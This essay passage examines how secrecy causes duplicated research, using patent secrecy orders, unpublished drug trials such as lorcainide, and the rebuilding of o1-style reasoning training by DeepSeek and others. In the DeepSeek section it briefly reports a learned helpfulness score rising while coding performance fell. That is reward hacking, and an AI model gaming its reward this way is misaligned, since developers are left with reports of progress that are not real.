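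Secrecy also reduced sales, at least at the chemical company Du Pont. Its wartime product catalogues included about 10% of the new chemical terms from patents that officials never considered for secrecy. The 1944 and 1946 editions included almost none of the terms from secret patents, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

The study does not measure how many outsiders rediscovered the secret inventions. Terms from secret patents became more common in books only after the orders ended, which suggests that the secrecy worked. This pattern does not rule out rediscovery, since a second inventor might have used different words or received a secrecy order too. The evidence that secrecy reduced follow-on work is stronger, and the loss resembles the drop in output among scientists who lost access to foreign research in 1914. This evidence is still incomplete because American patents did not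 list citations until 1947, so it misses any earlier follow-on work.

Secrecy orders are now rare. The patent office issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, or about one for every 5,000 of the 5.8 million applications.

### Why researchers keep partial results to themselves

A patent normally discloses an invention that already works. Competitors could avoid more repeated work if they also shared partial results, but the first to share may lose the race to complete the invention. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) models this problem as a treasure hunt in which solving one clue lets a player start on the next.

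A project consists of tasks, and some cannot begin until others are complete. Researcher i solves task u at a constant rate

aᵢ × sᵤ

where aᵢ is the researcher's ability and sᵤ is the task's simplicity. The first person to publish a solution gets a fixed reward Rᵤ. Researchers decide when to publish, and anyone who withholds a solution can begin the next task while everybody else is still stuck on the old one.

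Suppose two equally able researchers face two tasks in a row, and the first task is twice as easy as the second. The rewards are R₁ and R₂. If both researchers share their solutions immediately, each can expect (R₁ + R₂)/2. If one of them withholds the first solution until completing both tasks, while the other shares, the one who withholds can expect

(2R₁ + 7R₂)/12

If the reward for the second task (R₂) is more than four times the reward for the first (R₁), a researcher earns more on average by withholding the first result, provided the other researcher shares. With rewards of 1 and 10, sharing brings an average of 5.5 and withholding brings 6. Both researchers have the same incentive, so both withhold, and each is back to an average of 5.5. The project also takes longer. If a lone researcher would need an average of six months for the first task and a year for the second, two researchers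 who share finish in nine months on average, while two who withhold need eleven.

The waste grows quickly with the number of researchers. Suppose n researchers work through m tasks in a row, and each task would take one person a year on average. If they share everything, they finish in m/n years. If only the last task carries a reward, nobody has a reason to share, and the time needed is proportional to m. Ten researchers with 30 tasks would take three years with sharing and about 22 without. Without sharing, they would do about 220 person-years of work on a project that needs only 30.

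Banerjee and colleagues propose making the reward for each task proportional to its difficulty. When the tasks come in a row, they prove that nobody gains by withholding while the others share if, for every earlier task u and later task v,

Rᵤsᵤ ≥ α × Rᵥsᵥ

where α is the ablest researcher's share of the total ability. With two equal researchers α is one half, which gives the same limit of R₂ = 4R₁ as before. Proportional rewards make Rs equal for every task, so they meet the condition easily. In the example, this means rewards of 1 and 2, which bring an average of 1.5 for sharing and 1.33 for withholding. The rule also works for projects with branches, though there the earlier tasks need relatively larger rewards than the condition above requires.

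The rule would be hard to apply to competing companies because customers pay for a finished product, and nobody sets a separate price for each step towards it. Someone would also have to judge how hard a task is before anyone has solved it. A research funder could apply the rule more easily. The public Human Genome Project guaranteed its laboratories stable funding, and they agreed to release DNA sequences within 24 hours of obtaining them. Celera, its commercial competitor, relied on patents and contracts.

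*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that pay to stay in a race without knowing whether its first stage can be solved. In equilibrium, a firm that solves this stage early discloses the solution and collects a reward. A firm that solves it later keeps the solution secret, hoping that its competitor will soon quit. A firm that goes long enough without solving it gives up.

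In this model, a firm becomes discouraged when it hears nothing from its competitor. Suppose each firm starts with a 50% belief that the first stage is solvable and, if it is, would solve it at a rate of 0.5 a year. If each expects the other to disclose any solution, two years without success or news lower that belief to 12%. Later, a firm may abandon a problem that its competitor has already solved.

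Secrecy then reduces duplicated research, but only by making outsiders think a solvable problem is hopeless. Flerov could draw the opposite conclusion from silence about fission because physicists had published on it before, but outsiders have no such clue when a company has never published.

### Sharing during a contest

Immediate sharing also has a drawback. *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports a test of immediate sharing in a two-week online contest to improve an algorithm for computational biology. The 733 participants were mathematicians, programmers and scientists. The organisers randomly assigned them to groups with different disclosure rules and paid prizes for the best-performing solutions in each group. Under intermediate disclosure, everyone in a group could see and reuse each solution as soon as it was submitted.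 Under final disclosure, they could see each other's solutions only when the contest ended.

Final disclosure attracted more participants and more effort, and participants tried a wider variety of approaches. But much of the work went into approaches that performed poorly, according to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, an organisation that collects trials of innovation policies. Participants under intermediate disclosure studied each other's submissions and tried fewer approaches. Their scores rose smoothly and eventually clustered around the best one. They produced better solutions at lower cost, although they had less incentive to take part because anyone could build on their work.

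Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that intermediate disclosure is generally better. Each group had to be large enough to resemble a whole community of inventors, so there were few groups to compare. A single talented participant could have changed a group's results, especially where everyone else could copy the code. The more general finding is the trade-off between reusing good solutions and exploring different ones.

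The contest probably favoured sharing, because a computer scored every submission and participants could quickly see which approach was winning. In industry it may take years to learn whether an approach works, and by then everybody may have adopted the wrong one. Innovation Growth Lab suggests intermediate disclosure when an effective solution is already known, and final disclosure when nobody has found a workable one. Fusion research fits this advice reasonably well, since it began with varied designs and later shifted to the tokamak.

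Under final disclosure, some participants must have repeated approaches that had already failed for others. Organisers could reduce this duplication by publishing only the failed approaches. Participants could then avoid them without all copying the current leader, though they would have little reason to report their failures unless somebody rewarded them for it.

### Crash data from autonomous vehicles

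Developers of autonomous vehicles learn a great deal from crashes and near-crashes. One company's records could help others fix a fault before it hurts anyone, but companies rarely share them. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of autonomous-vehicle companies who worked with such data.

The interviewees described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage for their companies rather than a public good. The data were also expensive to collect and prepare, and contained much of what a company had learned about making its vehicles safer. Sharing the data could cause disputes even between teams at the same company.

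Patent law does little to get this information published. A record of a car misjudging a cyclist is not an invention, so a company cannot get a patent by disclosing it. In the treasure-hunt model, the record is a partial result with no reward of its own, and the company profits from it only by selling a safer vehicle. The model therefore predicts that companies will withhold such results.

Competitors then have to discover the same fault through their own testing or, at worst, their own crashes. Much of the harm from this duplicated research falls on passengers and other road users, as it does on patients when companies withhold clinical trials. Twelve interviews cannot show how many crashes sharing would prevent. Some records may be of limited use to competitors with different sensors and software, but a description of the situation the vehicle mishandled should be easier to reuse than the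 raw data.

Sandhaus and colleagues suggest deciding which safety knowledge should be public, building tools that make it easier to share, and helping companies with the cost of preparing the data. Financial help would remove one obstacle the interviewees described, but it would not compensate a company for losing its advantage over competitors, and that advantage is probably largest for the most useful safety data.

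## Unpublished drug trials

Most drugs that companies test on patients fail, and researchers have left many of the failed trials unpublished. Repeating these failures may well cost more than repeating successes. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) cites an estimate that 16% of drugs entering phase II trials, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works, eventually win American approval, or about five failures for every success. A success also becomes public once the drug goes on sale, whereas other companies can unknowingly repeat an unreported failure. If one company a year starts work on a hopeless idea and each takes three years to discover that it fails, the companies that start within a decade will spend a total of 30 years on it.

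Such repeats leave hardly any trace, but good evidence shows that many medical results never appear in full. *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence* (Chalmers and Glasziou, 2009) cites a review of 79 follow-up studies, which estimated that only 53% of the work presented in conference abstracts had appeared in full after nine years. Disappointing results were less likely to do so.

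### The lorcainide trial

Heart attacks often cause arrhythmias, or disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which often come shortly before death. In the 1970s doctors thought it obvious that a drug that suppressed arrhythmias would save lives. Around 1980 the cardiologist John Hampton and his colleagues in Nottingham tested a new one, lorcainide, on people who had just had a heart attack.

Patients received either lorcainide or a placebo, chosen at random, starting within an hour of admission and continuing for up to six weeks. The researchers thought that about 100 patients would be enough to detect a 25% fall in serious arrhythmias, but did not expect a trial of that size to show any effect on deaths. Lorcainide reduced serious arrhythmias, but 9 of the 48 patients on the drug died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo.

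In a 2015 article for the James Lind Library, Hampton explains why this did not worry them much. The overall death rate was about the 10% they had expected, the deaths had no obvious pattern, and they were used to confusing results from small trials. They also treated a difference in any outcome they had not planned to compare as only a hypothesis for further studies to test.

If lorcainide had no effect on survival, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time, which is uncommon but not rare enough to make chance an unreasonable explanation. At a death rate of 10%, each group should have had about five deaths, so part of the gap may have come from good luck in the placebo group. The rule about unplanned outcomes was also sensible, but following it meant running another study, which the team did not do.

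Hampton's team did try to publish the lorcainide trial, but *The Lancet* and two or three cardiology journals rejected the paper immediately. The manufacturer then dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the team moved on to drugs that dissolve blood clots. In 1993 somebody remembered the trial during a coffee break. The leading journals rejected the paper again, and the team found a publisher only after adding the words "publication bias" to the title. The paper appeared as Cowley, Skene and colleagues (1993), *The effect of lorcainide on arrhythmias and survival*.

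Journal editors rejected the team's paper, and the researchers then forgot about it for more than a decade, though nobody had ordered them to keep the deaths secret. Chalmers and Glasziou blame under-reporting in general mainly on researchers and sponsors, and much less on journal editors.

### The same danger in a larger trial

While the lorcainide results remained unpublished, American researchers set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether suppressing arrhythmias after a heart attack prevents deaths. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The trial tested encainide, flecainide and moricizine, three drugs related to lorcainide. Patients first took one of the drugs openly, and only those whose arrhythmias it suppressed entered the comparison with placebo.

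The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial in April 1989, after an average of ten months of follow-up. Their *Preliminary report* (1989) explains why, and Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* gives the final count, which is slightly higher.

| Trial | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on placebo | Ratio of death rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lorcainide, around 1980 | 9 of 48 (19%) | 1 of 47 (2%) | 8.8 |
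| CAST, preliminary report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) | 2.5 |
| CAST, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) | 2.4 |

CAST continued testing moricizine until August 1991. By then 17 of 665 patients had died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on the drug, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

CAST used different drugs from the lorcainide trial, followed patients for longer, and had about 15 times as many people in its encainide and flecainide comparison. But both trials relied on the same mistaken assumption, that a drug that suppresses abnormal heart rhythms must also prolong life.

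### What earlier publication could have changed

Hampton thinks the lorcainide deaths would have strengthened the early warnings in two reviews from 1988 and 1989. The 1988 review combined 14 trials and found the odds of early death about a third higher on the drug, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% reduction to a 95% increase. Adding the lorcainide trial with a simple weighted average would have moved that interval to an increase of about 4% to 105%, just enough to exclude no effect.

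Both reviews, however, were about lidocaine, as their titles show, so they would probably have left out a trial of a different drug even if it had been published promptly. A wider review could have included it. Teo, Yusuf and Furberg (1993) combined trials of the whole class of drugs and found that routine use after a heart attack was associated with more deaths, but by then CAST had already shown this.

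On its own, the lorcainide result was also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of death rates of about 1.2 to 67. Other evidence seemed reassuring. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an article on CAST's interim results, reports that the manufacturers' records on encainide and flecainide covered more than 3,000 earlier patients and gave no indication of the danger. A cardiologist who knew this might well have decided that the nine deaths were due to chance, or to a problem specific to lorcainide.

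A paper published in the early 1980s probably could not have replaced CAST, but it might have persuaded researchers to start a similar trial sooner. Even a short delay mattered if doctors were prescribing these drugs to patients like those in CAST. The preliminary figures imply about one extra death for every 22 people treated for ten months.

Researchers' inattention to earlier trials of these drugs may have done more damage than the unpublished trial. Hampton cites work suggesting that if they had combined the results as they came in, they could have helped avoid tens of thousands of early deaths, even before CAST reported.

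### How companies react to a competitor's failure

If companies ignored each other's failures, publishing them would not save much work. Krieger tested whether they do, using 10,637 drug projects (each one drug for one disease) that entered phase II between 1997 and 2014. He recorded when each company abandoned its project and whether a competitor had recently abandoned a similar one.

His model is

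exit rate = baseline × e^(β₁A + β₂B + β₃C)

where the baseline depends on the disease and on how long the project has been in phase II. A, B and C stand for three kinds of failure by a competitor. Each equals 1 for about six months after such a failure and 0 otherwise.

| What the failed project had in common | Coefficient | Change in exit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same disease and same biological target | 0.739 | +109% |
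| Same target, different disease | 0.158 | +17% |
| Same disease, different target | −0.048 | No clear change |

Companies therefore seem to learn from the failures that are most informative about their own drugs. In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug that worked on the same enzyme, citing epacadostat's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers Squibb stopped three trials of its own.

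Exits probably did not rise after a competitor's news just because similar drugs fail at about the same time. Krieger found no rise in exits before the news, and the rise afterward was about as large among projects too young to have finished their own first phase II trial.

Companies abandoned about 1.2% of projects per quarter on average, so doubling that rate for six months adds only two or three exits per 100 projects. Just a tenth or so of projects ever had a competitor fail with the same disease and target. Krieger estimates that without learning from competitors' failures, companies would have abandoned 129 (5%) fewer projects and spent about 420 more project-years on phase II work. He estimates that this learning led them to redirect more than $2 billion.

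This is a rough measure of how much work disclosed failures stop, and it probably misses a good deal because it counts only companies that were already testing a drug in phase II, not those that read about a failure and never started. It also does not show that the companies were right to stop. Two drugs with the same target can differ enough for one to succeed where the other fails, so some companies may have given up a useful drug.

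Disclosure can also encourage parallel work. A company that expects to learn from its competitors' trials risks less by starting its own, because it can stop early if theirs go badly. Consistent with this, projects with more than five competitors on the same target were about 24% more likely to end at any given time. Krieger takes this as a sign that companies had been willing to start weaker projects.

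### Registration and reporting rules

Registration means listing a trial publicly before it starts. This lets outsiders know that the trial exists and notice if its result is never published. Chalmers and Glasziou recount that by 2009 the World Health Organization, the World Medical Association and a committee of medical journal editors had all called for every trial to be registered.

A 2007 US law went further by requiring the sponsors of many trials to post summary results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of finishing. At first this applied mainly to approved products. Rules that took effect in 2017 extended the requirement to unapproved drugs, which is very important for making failures public, since failed drugs are usually never approved.

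Compliance did not improve as much as the rules. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials due to report results under the American law, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all.

A registry removes one obstacle that Hampton's team met, because no editor has to find the result interesting. Other researchers still have to look for the result and interpret it. Krieger notes that companies usually announce that they have stopped a project, but may publish the detailed findings years later or never. Competitors then know that something went wrong, but not whether the problem was the biological target or only that drug.

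### The 85% estimate

Chalmers and Glasziou's 2009 article is best known for its estimate that more than 85% of investment in medical research is wasted. They explained the arithmetic in Glasziou and Chalmers (2016), *Is 85% of health research really “wasted”?*. Of every 100 studies, researchers publish about 50 in full. About half of those reports, 25, are complete enough for others to use. About half of those 25 have no serious, avoidable design flaw. This leaves 12.5 useful studies, so the waste is

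1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5%

which they rounded down to 85%.

The last step assumes that design flaws are unrelated to publication, as they acknowledge in a footnote. If half of all studies are well designed, the share wasted could be anywhere from 75% to 100%, depending on how many of the well-designed studies are also well reported. Careful researchers probably tend to do both well, which suggests a figure somewhat below 87.5%.

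The estimate also counts each study as either fully useful or worthless, although people can still learn something from a trial with a design flaw. Much of the waste is reversible, because researchers can still publish an old trial or complete a poor report. Glasziou and Chalmers say this might recover up to 75% of the waste, but their own assumptions give 43%. Perfect publication and reporting would raise the number of useful studies from 12.5 to 50 per 100, recovering 37.5 of the 87.5 wasted studies.

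The evidence came mostly from clinical trials, but people often apply the percentage to all medical research. The 2016 article itself multiplies it by worldwide spending of $200 billion a year to estimate that $170 billion is wasted annually. But according to the 2009 article, evaluating treatments received less than 10% of British government and charitable spending on biomedical research, while basic research received over two-thirds. The two men thought it reasonable to assume that other research had similar problems, and later cited evidence that laboratory and animal studies did. Even so, the dollar figure is much less certain than the figures for trials.

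Very little of the estimate concerns duplicated research. An unpublished trial counts as waste because the money spent on it produced nothing that others could use. Later trials that repeat it are a further loss, which Glasziou and Chalmers call "incalculable" and leave out of the estimate. When a second team unknowingly repeats an unpublished failure, its trial could even count among the 12.5 useful studies if the team designs it well and publishes a full report.

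Duplication enters the calculation mainly through the design step. Chalmers and Glasziou found that more than half of new studies were designed without reference to systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the existing evidence on a question. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, calls the neglect of earlier evidence, including unpublished failures, a primary driver of the 85%, but this overstates its part in the calculation. The 2009 article cites a survey in which only 11 of 24 trial authors had known of the relevant reviews when they designed their studies. The sample is very small, and some of the other 13 trials may have been worth doing anyway. But the reviews were already available, so publishing more failures would not have been enough to inform the trial authors who missed them.

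## Reasoning models rebuilt from a withheld method

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering. It published test scores and a few samples of the reasoning, but not the training method. By 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had each announced a model with similar scores in mathematics and described how they trained it. Both companies knew that o1 worked, whereas the outsiders who took more than three years to rediscover RSA had not known that GCHQ had found anything.

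### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers first train a base model to continue text from web pages and books, then usually train it on examples of good answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained without those examples, going straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, or training by reward. R1-Zero earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for setting out its reasoning and answer in a fixed format, but DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself. A program can check a maths answer against the known one and test computer code by running it.

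The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and four are correct. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect on training. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

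DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 32 problems each, generating about 16 answers per problem, or 5.3 million in total. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and late in training it often wrote "wait" and went back over its work.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To train its main model, R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, rewritten to be readable, and then combined reinforcement learning with more examples. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. Guo and colleagues report that on the 2025 exam, held after R1's release, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%.

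### Step-by-step scores and tree search

Other researchers began with more complicated ideas. In October 2024, Qin, Li and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published *O1 Replication Journey*, a progress report meant partly to save others from repeating their mistakes. They studied eight samples of o1's reasoning that OpenAI had published, and noticed that the reasoning was longer for harder problems and that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked changes of direction.

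They considered four ways to produce similar text: tree search, a model that chose its own next action, a debate between two models, and written records of how people solve problems. They worked mainly on tree search, in which a program generates several possible next steps, scores them, and continues from the best. The scores come from a process reward model, which rates individual steps instead of the final answer.

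The computation needed for tree search grows quickly. With three continuations at each point and ten steps, the last round alone has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 steps for a single problem. Keeping only the three best candidates in each round cuts the total to at most 90, but this requires reliable scores. The group's first scoring model did badly on hard problems, so they replaced it with o1-mini, a smaller model in OpenAI's o1 series, and their replication then relied partly on the technology they were trying to replicate.

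Qin and colleagues used these trees to make 327 long solutions that included wrong turns and corrections. A small model trained on them solved 47.0% of 500 maths problems, compared with 38.6% after training on 327 direct solutions. This was a useful gain from very little data, but they still listed reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used as future work.

In November the same group tried a much simpler method, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024, *O1 Replication Journey*, part 2). They trained a larger model on tens of thousands of solutions obtained from o1. It solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. A difference of one problem means very little, but the group had roughly matched o1-preview on this exam without learning how OpenAI trained it.

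DeepSeek also tried process reward models and tree search, and listed both as unsuccessful attempts in the January 2025 version of its paper. With process reward models, it struggled to define a single step of reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. Tree search had to deal with far more possible continuations than in chess, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide it. The company added that its failures did not prove these methods could never work.

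A later version of the paper gives another reason for avoiding learned scores. A model can learn to score highly without giving better answers. When DeepSeek used a learned score for helpfulness, the score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Its technical report describes training the model with reinforcement learning after a short warm-up on examples, without process reward models or tree search.

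| Work | Published | Main route | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qin and colleagues | October 2024 | Tree search, then training on 327 examples | 47.0% on 500 maths problems |
| Huang and colleagues | November 2024 | Distillation from o1 | 43% on the 2024 AIME |
| R1-Zero | January 2025 | Reinforcement learning without examples | 77.9% on the 2024 AIME |
| R1 | January 2025 | Reinforcement learning and examples | 79.8% on the 2024 AIME |
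| Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | Reinforcement learning after a warm-up | 77.5% on the 2024 AIME |

OpenAI may have unintentionally encouraged the interest in process reward models. In 2023 it published research in favour of scoring individual steps, along with a large set of scored solutions that Qin and colleagues used. It did not say whether it had trained o1 this way.

### How much work the groups repeated

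By late November 2024, Huang and colleagues had listed replication efforts by six groups, including their own, DeepSeek's and Moonshot's. They scored each effort for transparency, and three groups got 0 out of 33 points for explaining their methods. Two of these were DeepSeek and Moonshot, which had so far announced early models without describing the training. At least two of the six groups tried process reward models or tree search, but the total is unknown because some groups hadn't explained their methods. One of the two might have stopped sooner if the other had reported its results earlier.

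The groups' costs are even less clear. Guo and colleagues put the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of processor time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The estimate excludes the base model and the preparatory experiments on a smaller model, and they give no separate figure for the methods they abandoned.

The disclosure-lag model gives a rough estimate of the repeated effort. If six groups were working and two found the method within 130 days, the fitted discovery rate is about 1.1 per group per year, the average wait for the first success is 53 days, and the repeated effort is about 1.8 group-years. The list of six is surely incomplete, since Alibaba also released a reasoning model that November. With twenty groups and two successes, the average wait rises only to 62 days, but the repeated effort rises to 6.8 group-years. These figures apply only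 to a search that begins after an announcement like OpenAI's.

### Did DeepSeek learn from OpenAI's outputs?

In late January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, which would have broken OpenAI's terms of use. It did not publish the evidence.

The suspicion was reasonable, because distillation works very well. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning alone, and it scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. A model of the same size scored 72.6% after training on R1's outputs. A company with a large supply of o1's reasoning could have avoided a lot of work. However, OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so Huang and colleagues had to prompt o1 carefully to get long solutions.

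*Nature* published a revised version of DeepSeek's paper in September 2025, together with its correspondence with the reviewers. In that correspondence, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that their base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but said nobody had added such answers deliberately.

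The dates support part of this account. The base model's training data ended in July 2024, two months before o1's release, so the web pages in it could have included answers from older OpenAI models but hardly any from o1. R1-Zero scored almost as well as R1 even though its training after the base model used no examples, which is good evidence that DeepSeek did not need o1's reasoning. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told *Nature* that he could not be completely certain, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

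R1's later training used about 200,000 non-reasoning examples, some reused from an earlier DeepSeek model, and the paper's account of the web pages does not cover these examples. DeepSeek has not released its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's outputs contributed. If they did, they may only have sped up the work, as espionage did for the Soviet atomic programme.

### What the announcement gave away

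OpenAI's announcement showed that a model like o1 was possible and also disclosed part of the method. It mentioned reinforcement learning and stated that o1 did better with more of this training and more time to reason. The published samples showed outsiders what the reasoning should look like. Anyone who paid for access could also test o1 and, with some effort, collect its solutions. A group that succeeded under these conditions found the missing details after OpenAI had disclosed the general direction.

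DeepSeek's researchers already had part of the method. In early 2024, months before o1, they had published the reinforcement learning algorithm they later used for R1, which makes it more plausible that they would eventually have built a reasoning model anyway. The announcement of o1 probably mattered most because it justified spending heavily on a method that might otherwise have seemed risky. Six groups announced results within about ten weeks of the o1 announcement, much as several people rediscovered affine scaling soon after Karmarkar's paper.

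An earlier rumour seems to have had less effect than o1's release. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve school-level maths problems. If this was an early form of o1, outsiders had heard of it about ten months before the release, but nobody else released a comparable model in that time. Other labs may have doubted the rumour, or started work and needed longer. Either way, the four months between o1 and R1 are weak evidence of how long other labs would have taken to find the method without OpenAI.

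### How far open models trail closed ones

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model such as R1. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test scores into one index of capability. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for some skills, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months.

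Test scores may also miss differences that matter to users. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but R1's maths scores did not make it equal to o1 at everything. Cloutier and colleagues think the open models of 2026 can do many of the same programming tasks as the leading closed models.

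A four-month lag in performance can overstate how late outsiders learn a method, because they may know the method but lack the computing power, data or base model to get the same results. When DeepSeek applied its own method to the 32-billion-parameter model, that model scored 31 percentage points lower than R1-Zero. Distillation can make the lag understate the delay, because a group can come close to another model's scores while knowing little about how its developer trained it.

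A developer can also describe how it trained a model without releasing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi k1.5, or release the weights and keep the training secret. Measuring how far outsiders' knowledge lags behind a developer's would require the dates when the developer first had a method working and when outsiders could describe it. Outsiders could describe o1's approach by January 2025 at the latest, but OpenAI has not published the date when it first had the approach working.

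## Unpublished safety research at AI developers

Frontier AI developers also withhold some of their safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent serious harm from them. When OpenAI withheld o1's training method, competitors at least knew from the announcement that there was a method to find. A company that shelves a safety result usually announces nothing, so outsiders rely on official statements, press reports and former employees. These sources show that companies withhold such research, but give little idea of how much of it others have repeated.

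### What companies withhold

Anthropic acknowledges withholding some information relevant to its safety work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

In November 2026 the nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had seen internal data and interviewed staff, but it reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made METR's conclusions harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV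 Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

The redacted evidence was about the speed of AI research in general. It does not show how many safety methods or failed safety experiments Anthropic has kept private.

The evidence about Google DeepMind is mostly hearsay. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules reportedly imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals, according to Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI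 edge* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites researchers who said the company held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

All three articles repeat the same newspaper report, so they are not independent evidence. The embargo reportedly applied to strategic papers on generative AI and may have affected little safety research. Reluctance to publish a model's weaknesses would affect more safety research, because much of it consists of looking for them.

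Google had reportedly tightened its publication rules before. *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* (Fox Business) cites a 2023 *Washington Post* report that Google's researchers could publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products.

Google published a model card, a short report on a model's tests and limitations, three weeks after it released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. That delay is short compared with those in classified research, but people were already using the model. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that the lawmakers also complained that the card lacked detail about outside testing.

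The best-known account of unpublished safety work at OpenAI comes from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there for just over a year. In his July 2025 essay *Reflections on OpenAI*, discussed by Willison (2025), he wrote that many people there worked on safety, mainly on practical risks such as hate speech and attempts to manipulate a model through its input, and that most of their work went unpublished. He had worked on a programming product, so he was describing other teams' work.

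An OpenAI researcher replied in an online discussion of his essay that the company published most of its work on the most extreme risks, but had done little of it. A former colleague recalled resistance to publishing such work on several projects. Both may be right, since approval could depend on the topic and the manager. Outsiders cannot estimate the amount of unpublished work from either comment.

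Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* cites a *Wired* report that OpenAI had also become more guarded about research on AI's economic harms, and that at least two employees had left over this. OpenAI's chief strategy officer then told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. If managers apply the same standard to safety, a researcher who finds a problem but cannot fix it may struggle to publish.

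Other results probably go unpublished because writing a paper takes weeks, and a small improvement to a safety filter may not seem worth that time. A safety team may also start on the next model and never return to its old results, just as the lorcainide researchers moved on to other drugs.

### Why paper counts cannot show what is missing

Two studies have counted the safety papers that companies published. Delaney, Guest and Williams searched company websites and a large archive of research papers for technical work on developing safe AI (*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 2024). Strauss, Moure and colleagues defined safety research more broadly, including the reliability of products already in use, and classified the papers with help from a language model (*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, 2025).

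| | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | January 2022 to July 2024 | January 2020 to March 2025 |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | The same three, Meta and Microsoft |
| Universities | None | Six in the United States |
| Safety papers | 80 | 1,178, of which 383 were corporate and 795 academic |

Of the 80 papers, 31 concerned better ways to train models with human feedback, and 19 concerned mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal calculations into concepts people can understand. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on interactions between AI systems, and none on controlling models that might work against their developers. Researchers at the three companies may still have worked on these subjects without publishing their results.

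Eighty papers would imply 160 projects if companies published half of their finished safety projects, and 400 if they published a fifth. The paper count gives no evidence for one total over the other, and it leaves out unfinished work and dead ends that nobody wrote up.

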